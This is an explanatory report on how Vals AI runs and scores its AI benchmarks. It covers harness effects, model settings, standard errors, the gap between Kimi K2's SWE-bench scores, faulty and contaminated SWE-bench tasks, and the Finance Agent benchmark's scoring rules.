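# Vals AI's benchmarks: how models are run, and what the scores can and cannot show

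## What Vals AI does and how a score is produced

Vals AI is a San Francisco company that tests AI models on professional work, such as financial analysis, legal research, tax and software engineering, and publishes the results on its website. Each test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A leaderboard, or board for short, is a public ranking of models by benchmark score. In November 2026 Vals AI ran 42 benchmarks, and its boards compared models by accuracy, cost and speed. The company also publishes indexes, each of which combines several benchmark scores into one number using stated weights. The main one is the Vals Index, which weights its parts by each sector's share of the US economy.

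Most published benchmark results for AI models come from the companies that build them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how these results have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where each developer highlights a selection of benchmarks. A reader comparing two models from their announcements may find different benchmarks, or the same benchmark run under different conditions. Vals runs the models itself under conditions it sets, so all the results on a leaderboard come from one tester, and their reliability depends on the details of its procedure.

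### The company and its customers

Rayan Krishnan and Langston Nashold started Vals after leaving a master's programme at Stanford University. They opened the boards to the public on April 11, 2024, after a small preview earlier that year, according to *Startup Aims to Revolutionise AI Testing with Independent Evaluation System* (2024), tech360.tv's retelling of a Bloomberg report. Built In's business listing, *Vals AI*, gives the founding year as 2023, but a profile also titled *Vals AI* by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives 2024.

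*Benchmarks for Industry*, an article published at the time by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the first leaderboards covered 15 models and four benchmarks. ContractLaw had questions on contracts, and TaxEval had questions on income tax. In CorpFin, the model received a commercial credit agreement and answered questions about its terms. LegalBench was an existing open benchmark of legal reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 led CorpFin with 64.8% of questions right and TaxEval with 54.5%. Many current benchmarks go beyond question answering and are agentic, meaning that the model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a terminal, sometimes for hours.

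Vals AI has raised $45 million, according to Sacra. 8VC, Bloomberg Beta, Sequoia Capital and Pear VC invested $5 million in a seed round, which Sacra dates to April 2024 and Wellfound's *Vals AI* dates to July. Pear VC had already invested before the launch, which may explain the two dates. 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* (2026) says the firm led the seed round. On August 13, 2026, Krishnan's *Series A* (2026) announced a further $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. Andreessen Horowitz led that round, 8VC and Bloomberg Beta invested again, and HRT Ventures and Next Ladder Ventures joined. The company's law firm, WSGR, also lists Pear VC as a participant. Krishnan reported that revenue had grown to eight times its total for 2025 and that the team had tripled in six months.

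The leaderboards are free to read. Sacra describes them as a way to win trust, and says the revenue comes from negotiated contracts with businesses and AI laboratories. The main product is a platform for private evaluations. A customer builds a test suite from its own material, adds checks that state what a correct answer must include or omit, and runs the suite on several models or on its own application. When the automatic grader has low confidence, the platform sends the answer to a human reviewer. Vals AI also offers tools that rerun the tests when the customer changes a prompt or switches models.

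A newer product, Vals Smith, builds a coding benchmark from a customer's code repository. It turns merged pull requests (changes the customer's programmers proposed and accepted) into tasks with hidden tests. Vals AI names the legal-software company Harvey and the model-hosting company Fireworks AI among those who trust it. Vals also licenses test data to companies for internal use. AI laboratories are among the buyers, so Vals takes money from companies whose models it ranks.

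Vals AI's work with government bodies has grown since the summer of 2026. It supplies benchmarks and data to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models before and after release. Vals AI's *Vals Public Sector* dates this arrangement to July, and the announcement says that NIST's use implies no endorsement. In November Vals joined NIST's AI Consortium, which develops measurement methods. Vals is also working with the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Virginia Tech to study how to evaluate military AI. Another project, Public Benefits Bench, tests how well models answer questions about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme.

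### Model and harness

A model is only the trained system, which takes in text or images and returns output. It cannot open a file, search the web or run a program unless other software, called the harness, carries out the action and returns the result. The harness also gives the model its prompt (the instructions and the question), tools, limits and working environment. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) say that the harness also manages permissions and recovery, and that performance on tasks involving such actions depends on the harness as well as the model.

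Suppose a benchmark's only task is to find a retailer's gross margin from its 200-page annual report, and the grader accepts one number. Harness A lets the model search the report and take up to 50 steps. The model finds revenue on one page and cost of sales on another, calculates the margin and scores 1. Harness B gives the same model only the first 40 pages and requires an immediate answer. Both figures are on later pages, so the model guesses and scores 0. The model, benchmark and grader are the same in both runs, but someone who saw only the scores could easily conclude that they came from two models of very different ability.

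Princeton University researchers saw something similar when they ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, a test of whether an AI system can reproduce published research results from the original code. Princeton's *HAL* reports that the model did far better when they switched from a harness named CORE-Agent to one that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The team then declared the benchmark solved. They also corrected some grading errors by hand, so the harness does not account for the whole gain.

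Vals AI runs every model on a board in the same harness so that, by its account, differences in score reflect the model and not the software around it. A shared harness removes differences in tools and limits, but a model may still do better with the kind of tools its developer trained it to use. Another harness could therefore rank the same models differently.

### From task to score

Vals AI has built a system called Valkyrie for running agentic benchmarks, and documents the sequence of steps it follows. Here, an agent is a model together with its harness.

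1. Valkyrie fetches the list of tasks from the service that hosts the benchmark, and records the version of the data set if the service publishes one.
2. For each task it creates a sandbox, an isolated computer in the cloud, with the processors, memory and network access that the benchmark prescribes, and installs the agent there.
3. The benchmark service writes the problem statement into the sandbox and adds whatever else the task needs, such as a code repository.
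4. The agent works until it finishes or its time runs out. Valkyrie enforces the limit itself and saves the files that the agent wrote.
5. The benchmark service grades the work in the same sandbox.
6. When every task has finished, the service computes the score of the run.

Vals tested the system with four agents on two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its accuracy results were consistent with the scores on those benchmarks' own leaderboards.

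During the fourth step, the harness calls the model repeatedly. Vals AI's *Model Library*, an open-source package, standardizes the format of calls to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other providers. Each call also includes settings: reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, temperature controls how random its word choices are, and an output cap limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it may produce.

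These settings differ from model to model. In the autumn of 2026, Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5.2 at "high" effort, Gemini 4 Hydrogen at "xHigh" and GPT-6.1 Terra at "max". It ran Tencent's Hy4 at a temperature of 0.9 with a limit of 64,000 output tokens, and Mistral Large 4 at a temperature of 1 with a limit of 256,000. For Inkling 2 Small, it used the settings recommended by the model's developer, Thinking Machines. Vals could hardly use identical settings for every model, because developers' effort levels have no common scale. Each score therefore applies to a model at one setting, and the same model at another effort level could rank differently and cost a different amount to run.

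Vals must also choose a host for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It compared several hosting companies with the models' own developers on 165 tasks in finance, coding and legal research. Every host's overall accuracy was within the margin of error of the developer's. But on the legal tasks alone, Kimi K3 scored 60.6% through Baseten and 75.8% through Moonshot, its developer. Chance may account for some of that gap, because there were so few tasks in each field.

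A score also depends on the format of the answer. When Vals AI tested Mistral's Magistral models in 2025, a large part of the lost performance came from output in the wrong format. Points lost this way mostly reflect how well a model follows instructions, not what it knows about mortgage tax or case law.

Grading is simplest when a program can check the result. SWE-bench tasks are real problems in software projects, and the grader runs tests on the repaired code. In a Vals AI tutorial, an agent that reads the problem but changes nothing scores 0. Written answers need a rubric, which is a list of checks, and often an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the answer meets each check.

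Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, a benchmark of tax questions, shows how the judge's decisions become a number. For each question,

task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation quality)

where citation quality is the share of the cited sources that lead to a real, authoritative document. Take an answer that earns 0.80 on the rubric and cites four sources, of which three hold up. The factor in brackets is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925, and the task score is 0.80 × 0.925 = 0.74. Had all four citations held up, the answer would have kept its 0.80; had none, it would have dropped to 0.56. Some checks are mandatory, and good citations cannot rescue an answer that fails one. A question that the agent does not answer in time scores 0. The benchmark score is the plain average over the 193 questions of the private test set, so the answer in this example adds 0.74 ÷ 193 to it, a little under 0.4 of a percentage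 point.

This way of scoring gives partial credit. Vals also computes an all-pass figure, the share of questions on which the model satisfied every check, so a partly correct answer earns no credit. The difference can be large. Vals reported a best Tax Agent Bench result of 45.6% among 28 models when it released its Finance Index, and 76.2% among 27 models when it released its Legal Index. The most likely explanation is that one index uses all-pass scoring and the other uses partial credit.

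### Models, agents and products

Vals holds the harness fixed when it tests models. When it tests agents, the harness is part of what it measures, and a model may run in its native agent, the harness its developer builds for it, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models or Codex for OpenAI's. On Robo-bench, a test of simulated robot control, every model runs in its developer's own coding agent. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 28.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.6%, but the benchmark cannot show how much of that gap comes from the model and how much from the agent.

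Vals also tests finished products, such as research tools for lawyers. In one study, it gave participants 200 questions on US law and scored the answers on accuracy (50%), support from valid legal sources (40%), and clarity and readiness for a client or colleague (10%). A product's score reflects everything its vendor has put into it, including databases and prompts as well as the model. The score can therefore help a law firm choose a tool, but it is a poor guide to how well the underlying model performs on its own.

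### Private and public questions

A high score means little if the model's training data contained the benchmark's tasks or answers, a problem called contamination. They can enter the data directly or through synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. Vals therefore keeps three separate data sets for most of the benchmarks it builds. Anyone can read the public validation set, which shows what the tasks look like. Companies can license a larger private validation set for their own testing, and Vals provides statistical evidence that results on it correlate with results on the test set. Vals keeps the test set private and bases its published scores for these benchmarks on that set alone.

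Keeping the test questions secret protects better against memorised answers than against training on similar questions. A developer with a licensed validation set could tune a model on it, unless the licence forbids this, and the stronger the correlation Vals demonstrates between the validation and test sets, the more of the gain should carry over to the test set. The test questions also pass through a developer's servers when Vals calls a model through that developer's own service, as it did with GPT-6.1 Terra. *Investing in Vals*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026) for Andreessen Horowitz, mentions that Vals limits the number of runs on its private sets. That reduces the exposure but does not end it. None of this is evidence that a developer has exploited either route.

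Vals runs selected public benchmarks as well as its own, including SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and IOI, a set of problems from the programming olympiad. To make the scores comparable, it runs every model itself instead of copying developers' figures, and says it uses the same harness and settings for each. "Settings" can only mean those of the harness, since effort and temperature vary by model. Because the tasks are public, models may also have seen them in training. If that has raised some models' scores more than others', testing them under equal conditions will not correct the ranking.

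Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that leading models score so high, or so close together, that the benchmark no longer separates them. On ClaimBench, where a system must say whether an excerpt from a company filing supports a claim, language models score between 99.2% and 100%. CorpFin, one of the original benchmarks, no longer separated models well enough, and in May 2026 Vals replaced it with a test of financial modelling in Excel, according to Li and colleagues. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that builds its own benchmarks, the speakers consider saturation less alarming than it seems. Because Vals keeps replacing its tests, a 2024 score and a 2026 score may come from different tasks.

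### Two kinds of standard error

Along with its scores, Vals AI reports a standard error, which estimates how far a score would typically move by chance if someone repeated the measurement. It uses one formula for benchmarks it runs once and another for benchmarks it runs several times, currently three.

For a single run, the calculation starts from the scores on individual questions, x₁ to xₙ, with mean x̄:

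SE = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ÷ (n − 1) ] ÷ √n

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, its mean score is 0.6. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 24. Dividing by 99 and taking the square root gives 0.492, and dividing that by √100 gives 0.049. The score is 60% with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points.

Those 4.9 points mainly reflect the choice of questions, because another 100 of the same kind would have been a little easier or harder for this model. Vals warns that the figure does not cover variation between prompts, random seeds or deployment settings, or the randomness of the model's own output. The figure does include some of the randomness in the model's output, since a lucky answer changes the spread of the scores like any other answer, but a single run is not enough to separate it out.

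The size of this error matters when scores near the top of a board are close. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Hydrogen led Tax Agent Bench with 52.30%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 51.78%. The gap is about the value of one of the 193 questions. For a score near 52% on that many questions, the single-run formula gives a standard error of up to 3.6 points. Both models faced the same questions, so they share part of the error, and the difference between them is less uncertain than the two error bars suggest. Even so, half a point is weak evidence for ranking one above the other. Vals had first announced Carbon's score as 48.86%, and it did not explain the change in either announcement.

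For benchmarks with several runs, Vals ignores the individual questions and compares the averages of the runs, a₁ to a_R, with mean ā:

SE = √[ Σ(aᵣ − ā)² ÷ (R − 1) ] ÷ √R

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions three times and scores 58%, 60% and 62%. The squared deviations from the mean are 4, 0 and 4. Their sum divided by 2 is 4, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 2. Dividing it by √3, for the three runs, gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Because the questions stay the same, this figure measures only how much the model's results vary when it repeats the test, not how much they would vary with different questions. Vals has used this method for AIME, a mathematics contest for secondary-school students, and for CaseLaw, a set of questions on Canadian court cases.

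In these examples, 60% ± 4.9 and 60% ± 1.2 describe the same model on the same 100 questions. The second bar is narrower because it leaves out the larger source of uncertainty, though a visitor who saw the two scores on different boards might think the second was a more exact measurement. The narrower bar is also less reliable than it looks, because it estimates the spread from only three runs. A 95% interval normally extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, but with three runs it has to extend 4.3 standard errors, which here is 5 points.

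## Kimi K2 on SWE-bench: a score about half the developer's own

In July 2025 Vals AI ran Kimi K2 Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 34%, which Vals AI's *Updates* (2025) called "barely more than half" of the score Moonshot had published. The single-run formula gives the Vals score a standard error of about 2 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The details both companies published about their runs rule out some causes but don't establish which of the remaining ones is responsible.

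### The benchmark

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. Each starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) for one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set fails on the old code and passes on a correct fix. The other already passes on the old code, so it catches changes that break something else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and each task is worth 0.2 percentage points of the score.

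The original SWE-bench dates from 2023, and some of its tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it released 500 that passed, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Most are small jobs, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* estimated that 196 would take a developer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

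### Moonshot's figure

Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) gives three scores for the model on SWE-bench. K2 scored 51.8% when it wrote a single patch without working as an agent or running tests. With a command line and a file editor, and one attempt per task, it scored 65.8%. When it made several attempts and Moonshot's verifier picked the best, it scored 71.6%. The 65.8% score is the one to compare with Vals's 34%, because both come from an agent with one attempt per task. K2 solved 329 tasks in Moonshot's run and 170 in Vals's.

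Moonshot AI ran Kimi K2 without extended reasoning and capped its output at 8,192 tokens in the runs with tools. The company recommended a temperature of 0.6 for general use.

A week before publishing its own result, Vals noted that Moonshot's figure would top its board. Claude Sonnet 4 had led the board in June with 65.0%.

### What Vals found in the responses

Vals examined the model's responses and reported two faults. The first was that K2 often put its tool calls in the text of its reply, where the harness could not act on them.

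To let a model call tools, the harness sends the hosting company a list of them and the conversation so far, in a standard format. The host's serving software converts these into the token format the model learned in training, with special markers where each turn begins. The model writes its call between further markers. The serving software must recognise these, extract the call and return it to the harness as structured data. If the model omits a marker, or the software fails to recognise one, the harness receives the call as ordinary text and does not run it.

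Vals AI reproduced this fault at several popular hosting companies. When it discarded these errors, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. If Vals did this by leaving the affected tasks out of the count, it excluded about 28 of them, since 170 solved tasks are 34% of 500 and 36% of 472.

The second fault was that K2 often got stuck repeating itself and produced long, wrong responses, which Vals described as common in models at zero temperature. At that setting, the software always picks the most probable next token, so once more repetition becomes the most likely continuation, no random choice interrupts the loop.

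### Model, harness, host or settings

If Moonshot's figures are sound, a lack of coding ability cannot explain the result, because the same model solved 51.8% of the tasks without using an agent's tools. Moonshot says the team behind OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, supported the SWE-bench evaluation, so its own staff did not produce the figures alone. The model probably did contribute to the faults. Moonshot says hard reasoning or unclear tool definitions can lead K2 to produce excessive output and incomplete tool calls. It also built a module called the enforcer, which keeps the model to the correct format once it has started a tool call. K2 would produce more broken calls on a host without that module.

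Testing at several hosts rules out a mistake by one company, but not a mistake that many hosts shared. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a mistake in its own software, a widely used open-source program for serving models. An engineer sent 4,000 requests to a later version of K2. Moonshot's own service returned 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones, while vLLM returned 218 valid calls. The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. Moonshot corrected the files that caused this fault for both the original K2 and the later version. After the fixes, vLLM returned 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325.

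Hosts still differed in November 2025, when Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* found that 72% of tool calls from the later version of Kimi K2 had the correct format through Together AI, compared with 100% through Fireworks and Moonshot itself.

This weakens the inference from Vals's 2-point gain. A missing marker can spoil any reply, even one without a tool call, so discarding the visible tool-call errors would not remove all the damage from the score. Vals did not name the hosts it tried, so it is unclear whether they had this fault in July.

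Zero temperature is the other strong candidate for explaining the low score. Moonshot recommends a different setting, and the repetition Vals saw is consistent with zero temperature. But Moonshot itself ran K2 at zero temperature on two tests of tool use, τ²-Bench and ACEBench, and reported scores of 66.1% and 76.5%. The setting does not ruin the model's tool use in general, though the model may have more chances to fall into a loop during a long coding task. Moonshot later had a similar problem with K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings.

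As for the harness, two other models lost far less in it:

| Model | Vals AI, mid-2025 | Developer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.0% | 72.7% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 | 68.8% | 74.9% | 6.1 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 34% | 65.8% | 31.8 |

A generally broken harness would have lowered all three scores. If K2 had lost as much as Claude Sonnet 4, it would have scored about 58%, so some 24 points need an explanation specific to K2. The most likely explanation is zero temperature together with faulty formatting somewhere between the harness and the model, but a poor fit between K2 and the harness's tools could produce the same symptoms. Rerunning K2 in the same harness, at a temperature of 0.6 and through Moonshot's own service, would have helped to separate these causes. Vals AI's *Kimi K2 Instruct* (2025) now lists Moonshot as the default host and a temperature of 0.3, but it still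 gives the July account of the SWE-bench result, and the benchmark's leaderboard no longer includes K2.

### GPT-5 and the missing 23 tasks

The GPT-5 gap has a partly different explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) announced 74.9% on August 7. Vals ran the model at high reasoning effort and published 68.8% on August 26. *Introducing GPT-5* states that OpenAI's figure covers only 477 of the 500 tasks. The other 23 would not run on OpenAI's systems. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* later reported that the company had fixed this and now uses all 500.

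The omission can explain only part of the gap. Even if GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score on the full set would have been 0.749 × 477 ÷ 500, or about 71.5%, still 2.7 points above Vals's result. The real effect was probably much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for similar reasons, and calculates in *SWE-bench Verified* that dropping them would move GPT-5 Mini's score on another board by 0.1 points. That leaves the harness, the settings and run-to-run chance to explain most of the 6.1 points.

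### Relative and best-achievable performance

When Vals released its first SWE-bench results in June 2025, it warned that they "show relative performance, not each model's best possible accuracy." The second half of that statement is plainly right, since all three models in the table did better elsewhere. The first half depends on how evenly the shared harness holds models back. Let b be the score a model can reach in the harness and settings that suit it best, and l the points it loses in the shared harness. The gap between models A and B on the board is then

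observed gap = (b_A − b_B) − (l_A − l_B)

and it equals the gap in best scores only when both models lose the same amount. The developers' figures can stand in for b, although developers choose their own conditions. GPT-5 then leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 2.2 points at best and by 3.8 on Vals's board, which is fair agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 leads K2 by 6.9 points at best and by 31 on Vals's board. For K2, the board showed performance relative to other models in one particular setup, and a reader could not safely carry that over to another.

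Unequal losses can also reverse a ranking. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In Terminus, the benchmark's default harness, GPT-4.1 scored 30.3% and K2 scored 25.0%. In Moonshot's in-house harness, K2 rose to 30.0% and GPT-4.1 fell to 8.3%. Moonshot ran the comparison and had good reason to make its harness suit its own model, so the swing may be unusually large.

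Such differences can arise when a model is trained on a particular tool format. Moonshot trained K2 mainly on tool descriptions written in the programming language TypeScript, and K2 labels each call with the tool's name and a running number. Moonshot also included the more common JSON format in part of the training data so that the model would work with other companies' software. A model without such preparation may lose points for misusing an unfamiliar tool even when it could fix the bug. That loss belongs in the score for someone who plans to run several models in the same software, but it is misleading for someone who will use each model in its native agent.

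Evaluators have tried to make the losses more even. Vals now uses mini-SWE-agent, a small harness from the benchmark's makers whose only tool is bash, the standard command line. Vals leaves most settings at the provider's defaults, and its *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) acknowledges that some models may have better harnesses. GPT-5 scores 69.0% in this setup, one task more than in August 2025. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent read the model's commands out of its text and set the temperature to zero where possible, while version 2 uses structured tool calls and leaves the temperature unset. SWE-bench warns that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

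Epoch AI instead supplies bash and editing tools in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats, reasoning that other developers often adopt them. Scores rose significantly when it upgraded its harness, task environments and token limits in February 2026.

### How often evaluation software goes wrong

Vals looked for faults in the K2 run after its score fell far short of a published one. Without the published score, 34% might have looked like an ordinary weak result. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied failures in 57 open-source evaluation harnesses, a term they use broadly for programs that load models and data, run the tests and compute the scores. They collected 19,638 GitHub issues and used a language model, checked against human labels, to sort the 16,560 that were about running evaluations.

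The largest share of issues, 41.4%, arose where a harness connects to models, data sets and judges, which is also where K2's tool calls went wrong. Nearly half of the issues in preparing the model involved remote services, such as failed logins, changed addresses and rate limits. Most of these problems are at least visible, because the run stops or the user complains of a missing feature.

Silent errors, in which the code runs normally but produces a wrong result, are more dangerous for a leaderboard. They made up 8.3% of the issues, or roughly 1,370. Zhao and colleagues also describe one harness that ran Meta's Llama-2-7B on a trivia benchmark through two serving programs. The model scored 61.5% through one and 7.0% through the other because the programs handled the text differently. Only 22.8% of the harnesses could estimate the uncertainty of a score, and 8.8% could warn users when results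 dropped between runs.

These percentages are based on what people report, including feature requests and questions, so they do not give the chance that a given evaluation is wrong. A trivial complaint also counts as much as a bug that corrupts every score. The sample consists of popular public projects, so it cannot show how Vals's own software compares.

### The end of SWE-bench Verified

By 2026 the benchmark had become a larger problem than the harness. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February, after auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that required details missing from the issue. In one task, the hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working fix that calls the function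 something else fails.

OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem statements.

The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed them all could score at most 83.6%. On Vals's final board, last updated on September 1, 2026, 17 entries score higher. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable, and some models may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code. But an obvious alternative is that they memorized the published fixes.

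Vals dropped SWE-bench Verified from the Vals Index in August 2026 and has archived the leaderboard as saturated. Claude Opus 5 finished first with 97.0%, three tasks ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, a benchmark of longer tasks with 731 in its public set. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken, and engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are faulty. Some have tests that are too strict, or instructions that are incomplete or misleading, which can lower scores. Others have tests that check too little, which raises scores by letting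 incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models.

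## Finance Agent: how tools, grading rules and private questions shape a score

Finance Agent is Vals's benchmark for the work of a junior financial analyst. Each task is a question about one or more public companies, and the model has to find the right documents, extract the figures and work out an answer. Most of the evidence is in filings, the reports that US-listed companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The most important filing is the 10-K, a company's annual report.

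Vals built the original benchmark with Stanford researchers, a major international bank and other industry experts. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3% on the first version, at an average cost of $3.69 per answer, according to The Decoder. Vals has revised the benchmark three times, releasing v1.1 at the beginning of 2026, v2 on May 12 (according to Vals AI's *News*) and v2.1 in October. Vals tested 81 models on v2 before archiving it, and has described that version in detail.

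### How a model works through a question

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) divides the v2 questions into nine categories. Some mainly require finding and comparing information, such as how Walmart, Costco and Target each divide their money between investment, dividends and debt. Others require building something from the figures, as when a financial modelling question asks for a discounted cash flow model, which estimates what a business is worth from the cash it is expected to produce. The best scores are 84.8% in earnings analysis and 34.5% in financial modelling.

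One sample question asks whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025, in which year it came closer to owing them, and what its medical loss ratio was in each year. This ratio is the share of premium revenue an insurer spends on medical costs. US rules set a minimum of 80% or 85%, depending on the type of plan, and an insurer that falls below it owes rebates.

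The harness supplies six tools. A model could use them on this question as follows:

1. It uses the filing search to find Centene's 10-Ks for 2020 and 2025 in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. A separate web search covers everything outside EDGAR.
2. It passes the address of each filing to the page parser, which downloads the document. The harness stores the text in a database.
3. It queries the stored text with the retrieval tool, asking for medical costs and premium revenue. This saves it from reading hundreds of pages in full.
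4. It sends the two divisions to the calculator.
5. It writes the answer and submits it.

The sixth tool returns past share prices, which this question doesn't need. It accounts for at most 4.22% of the calls made by the models whose tool use Vals has charted.

In the sample answer, which passed every check, the model divided medical costs of $157,702 million by premium revenue of $171,556 million to get 91.9% for 2025. The same calculation for 2020 gave 86.2%. Both ratios are above 85%, so the model concluded that Centene owed no rebate on a company-wide basis and had come closer to owing one in 2020.

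The tools search, store and calculate, but the model has to choose what to look for and how to use it. Centene also reports revenue from services. If the model had added this to premium revenue, the 2020 ratio would have been 83.1%, below the 85% minimum, and the conclusion for that year would have been wrong even with correct arithmetic.

Most frontier models use the calculator more than any other tool, while weaker models use more of their calls on searches that find nothing useful. Vals AI suggests that the best models perform well partly because they use tools heavily. Strong performance may also lead to more tool use, since a model that finds the right figures quickly has more to calculate. On one discounted cash flow question, Claude Opus 4.7 finished in 12 turns and ran many calculations in parallel. GPT 5.4 Nano took 34 turns, 27 of them for calculations it made one at a time, and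 its results were close to the correct figures but outside the permitted margin.

A separate Vals experiment gives better evidence that tools affect scores. For its Web Search Index, Vals gave four models the same finance and legal tasks twice, first with the search tool from each model's developer and then with one from the search company Exa. All four scored higher on the finance tasks with Exa. Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks* reports that Grok 4.5's score rose from 32.1% to 41.9%, and Claude Fable 5's from 44.8% to 53.6%. Grok's gain of 9.8 points is about the gap between first and 23rd place on the Finance Agent v2 board, where every model uses the same search tool.

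The harness also limits each question to two hours, and later answers score zero. Vals chose the limit by measuring how long frontier models needed and adding a comfortable margin. The slowest model on the leaderboard, Qwen 3.8 Max 0902, averaged 49 minutes, so the limit probably affects few answers. Vals runs each model through the test three times and publishes the average score with a standard error over the runs.

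### Dealbreakers, partial credit and all-pass

The rubric for each question gives every check a weight according to its importance. Some checks are dealbreakers, meaning facts or figures without which the answer would be of no use. An answer that fails a dealbreaker gets no credit, however good the rest is. If check i has weight wᵢ and the answer scores sᵢ on it, from 0 to 1, then

partial credit = Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ if the answer passes every dealbreaker, and 0 otherwise

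all-pass = 1 if the answer passes every check, and 0 otherwise

Partial credit is the main score on the board.

Take an invented question about a retailer's operating margin, the share of its sales left after running costs. It has four checks:

- The margin in 2025 was 8.4% (weight 4, dealbreaker).
- The margin in 2024 was 7.9% (weight 3).
- Lower freight costs explain most of the rise (weight 2).
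- The company has since restated its 2024 figures (weight 1).

The weights add up to 10, so the scores work out like this:

| Answer | Partial credit | All-pass |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every check | 100% | 100% |
| Misses only the restatement | 90% | 0% |
| Gives only the 2025 margin | 40% | 0% |
| Misses only the 2025 margin | 0% | 0% |

The dealbreaker rule lowers the last answer's score from 60% to zero. Without the rule, that answer would score higher than the one that gives only the 2025 margin.

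Partial credit and all-pass can also rank models differently. Suppose one model misses the restatement, or something equally minor, on each of ten such questions, so it gets 90% for partial credit and 0% for all-pass. Another model answers six questions perfectly and fails the dealbreaker on the other four, so it gets 60% on both measures. The first model is the better choice for an analyst who will check and complete every answer. The second produces more answers ready to use, though the analyst would still have to find the four bad ones.

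Gemini 4 Argon has the best partial-credit score on v2, 65.40%. Vals AI gives the best all-pass score as 55.79% in one place and 50.88% in another. The lower figure may predate the newest models. The best scores on the two measures are therefore either 9.6 or 14.5 points apart.

If the 55.79% figure is also Argon's, we can use the smaller gap to estimate roughly where Argon lost its points. Partly correct answers would have contributed 9.6 points to its partial-credit score. If each of them earned between 50% and 80%, they made up between 12% and 19% of all answers. Since 55.79% of answers were perfect, between a quarter and a third would have received no credit. Most of Argon's lost points would then come from failed dealbreakers or missed deadlines, and few from minor omissions.

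*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar benchmark with a more lenient rule, in which the score is the points earned divided by the points available. It has 928 questions and was developed at Rogo, a company that makes AI for finance. One question asks for the expected growth in the recurring revenue of Udemy's business division, with ten points for the final percentage and about twice as many for the steps before it. An agent that got every step right but made a mistake in the final division would keep about two-thirds of the points. Under Vals's rule, it would get zero if the percentage were a dealbreaker.

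Rogo's judges also read the agent's tool calls and calculations, so they can credit correct work that never reached the final answer. That makes the score more useful for finding where an agent goes wrong. Vals's score better reflects what matters to someone who has to act on the agent's answer. The best of the ten systems that Wang and colleagues tested scored 58.8%, but the two benchmarks have different questions and rules, so that figure is not comparable with Argon's.

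### Three versions of one benchmark

The name Finance Agent covers tests that differ a good deal from each other:

| | v1.1 | v2 | v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 537 | 927 | Revised |
| Tools | Filing search, web search, page parser, retrieval | The same four, plus calculator and price history | No change announced |
| Numerical tolerance | Looser | Tighter | No change announced |
| Scoring | One score per question | Weighted checks with dealbreakers | Revised rubrics |
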